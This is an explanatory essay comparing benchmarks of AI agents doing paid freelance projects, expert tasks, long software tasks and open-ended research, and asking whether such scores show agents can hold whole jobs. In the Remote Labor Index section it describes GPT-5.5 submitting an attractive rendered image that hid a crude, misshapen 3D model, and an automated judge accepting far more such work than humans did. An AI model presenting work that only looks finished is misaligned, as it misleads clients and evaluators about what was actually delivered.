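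These tests differ too much for their scores to form a single trend. But the best agents in 2026 still failed about half of the tasks in each of the later two tests, even though people had chosen the tasks and decided what counted as success.

### Projects that somebody paid for

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that people had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The projects included a floor plan, an animated advertisement and a set of product designs. On average, they had taken professionals 29 hours and cost $633.

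For each project, the agent received a written brief and the files it needed, both supplied by the freelancer who had done the work. A person had therefore already found out what the client wanted and which files mattered before the agent started. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people judged each piece of work and the majority decided.

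The researchers left out projects that required talking to a client and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These were reasonable choices for a test that others can repeat, but they removed much of what the sceptics say a job involves. A high score on the remaining projects therefore wouldn't prove the sceptics wrong.

The best agent at launch, in October 2025, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

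Besides better models, the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. An employer could use the same setup, so the improvement is real, but it came from the whole system and not only from the model.

People also still had to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores for older agents matched those of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the model in the right software to notice this. A client who couldn't do so might pay for the design and learn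 of the problem only when a builder pointed it out.

### When experts prefer the AI's work

The highest scores come from OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

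By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, so this is good evidence that AI can do substantial pieces of skilled work.

One task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. The agent receives the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up some international standards. Everything it needs is in the files or on the web. A real account manager might also need to find out whether the customer pays late or when the factory can deliver.

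The three tests differ in how much people had decided before the agent began.

| | TheAgentCompany | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people specified beforehand | The task, the tools, the colleagues and the checkpoints | The brief, the files and a finished human version | The instructions, any files and a finished human version |
| Who judged success | Programs, and a language model for some checkpoints | Trained evaluators who imagined a reasonable client | Industry experts |
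| What the agent still had to work out | How to do the task, and when to ask a colleague | How to do the work | How to do the work, and what to look up |
| Best score | 30.3% completed, in the original study | 15.8% accepted, July 2026 | 74% won or tied, February 2026 |

In the same month, the best score was 74% on GDPval but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Multimedia work was much harder for the agents than documents and spreadsheets. The best score on a third test, APEX-Agents, was 30%, although its tasks in banking, consulting and law took people only about two hours. The agents had to work among many irrelevant files, and the test's creators had refined the tasks to make them hard for models. Because the scores differ so much, a company can't infer from any one of them how much of its own work an AI agent could do.

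Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on all three tests wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Those people would still be managing the AI agent, as the people around the AI-run shops often were.

### Tasks that take a person all day

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and has agents attempt the same tasks, most of which involve software. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time, called the agent's time horizon. A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the task would take a skilled person. The agent might finish it in ten minutes.

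*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model behind the first office shop, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only estimate a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

Few owners would accept a shopkeeper that gets half its tasks wrong, and a stricter standard gives much shorter times. METR's kind of curve can be written as:

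chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The same agent then succeeds 50% of the time at 16-hour tasks, 80% at four-hour tasks, 90% at tasks of an hour and 47 minutes, and 99% at tasks of about ten minutes.

The longest time horizons are also uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. A very capable agent fails few of them, so its time horizon depends heavily on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

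The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety accepts that this holds in areas such as coding, but found that agents were no less likely to succeed at freelance projects that had taken people longer. The agents couldn't do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

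Most of a shop manager's tasks are short, as they are in Vending-Bench. Much of the difficulty is in knowing which one to do next, and a time horizon doesn't measure that. A year of running a shop is therefore not like a single 2,000-hour task, and a time horizon of that length is the wrong test of whether an agent can do it.

### Research without an answer key

Research is a useful comparison because AI companies are trying hard to automate it and have given their agents plenty of computing power. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two AI papers that were not yet public. One was about the characters that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving unfamiliar data. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer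 each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the scaffold and handled some logistics, but didn't do the research engineering. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand. Of the 11 who answered a question about how the agents might fail, nine wrongly expected them to get stuck on errors.

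The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests that couldn't show whether the ideas were right. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

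The agents' response to criticism is the best evidence that doing tasks well isn't enough. The AI reviewers available to them found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the serious ones among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. An agent can write a good caveat for a paper that shouldn't be published.

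Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold and got similar results, so the failure wasn't limited to one model. Stronger models have appeared since.

Nobody knows whether these AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. If they can, engineers could reward models for work that passes review, and research judgement would become one of the skills that Patel calls grindable.

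OpenAI's staff use agents for research tasks. In September 2026, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. The agents rarely did high-level planning.

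TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. These are shares of all tasks, while the September figure covers only successes, so they aren't directly comparable. For example, if agents succeed at 60 long tasks in 100 and need help with more than half of those, they complete fewer than 30 alone.

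These are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers choose the agents' tasks. The rate could rise because the agents get better or because people learn which tasks to give them. It could also understate progress if people now assign harder tasks. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI distinguishes between doing research tasks and being a researcher. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The intern works on questions that people have already chosen.

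### Fewer people, but still people

The piece-by-piece view is strongest as a prediction about how much work people will have left. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of job tasks. They found that AI is improving steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Because they included only tasks that a language model could attempt, their study shows that many parts of many jobs are getting easier to automate, but not that those parts add up to a whole job.

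An employer can still save a lot without automating a whole job. Suppose eight people each work 40 hours a week, and an AI agent takes over 30 hours of each person's tasks. Each person still has 10 hours of their own tasks, plus five hours of choosing tasks for the agent and checking its work. That adds up to 120 hours for the whole group, which is only enough work for three people, so the other five could lose their jobs.

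Freelance platforms show signs of both effects. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* cites a study in which postings for the writing and coding work most exposed to AI fell 21% relative to less exposed work within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. It also reports that Freelancer.com's listings for people to correct AI-made work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026. One editor spent two or three hours on each card in an AI-made tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. The increase in correction work shows that some of the human work has moved to a different stage and a different person, who wouldn't appear in a count of the tasks that AI completed. It doesn't show that AI is getting worse, since people are also using more of it.

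OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, also finds that demand is shifting between services. AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours of work. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that each task AI learns leaves less for people to do, though it doesn't rule that out for other kinds of work.

So the piece-by-piece view may be right about employment but wrong about whether AI agents can hold jobs. On present evidence, agents do many tasks well when people have chosen and described the tasks, but less well when they have to judge whether the work is worth doing or good enough. Sceptics can't assume this limit is permanent, since scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year and OpenAI's agents needed less help after seven months.

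### A test of a whole role

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do in practice, because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely and computers can grade. It proposes giving agents long, messy tasks in the real world and studying a few attempts closely. Such tasks are closer to a job than benchmark tasks are, but somebody still chooses them for the agent.

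The missing test would give an AI agent a role and leave it to find the tasks. For example, a company with 20 similar branches could put AI agents in charge of the office work at ten and new hires in charge of it at the other ten. Each would get the same job description, budget, tools and authority, but no list of tasks. All could ask for help, and the company would log every answer, reminder and correction it gave and how long each took. The test would last at least a year, so that there was time for a bad decision, such as signing a bad contract, to cause problems for whoever made it.

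At the end, auditors would look for things that somebody should have done and nobody did, such as renewing the insurance or noticing that a good customer had stopped ordering. A success rate covers only the tasks on the list, so an AI agent could complete 99% of them and still leave a branch uninsured.

If the AI-run branches did about as well as the others and needed no more help than a new employee does, the piece-by-piece view would be right about that role. If the agents' finished work was excellent but the auditors kept finding tasks nobody had done, the company would still need someone to decide what the agents should do next.
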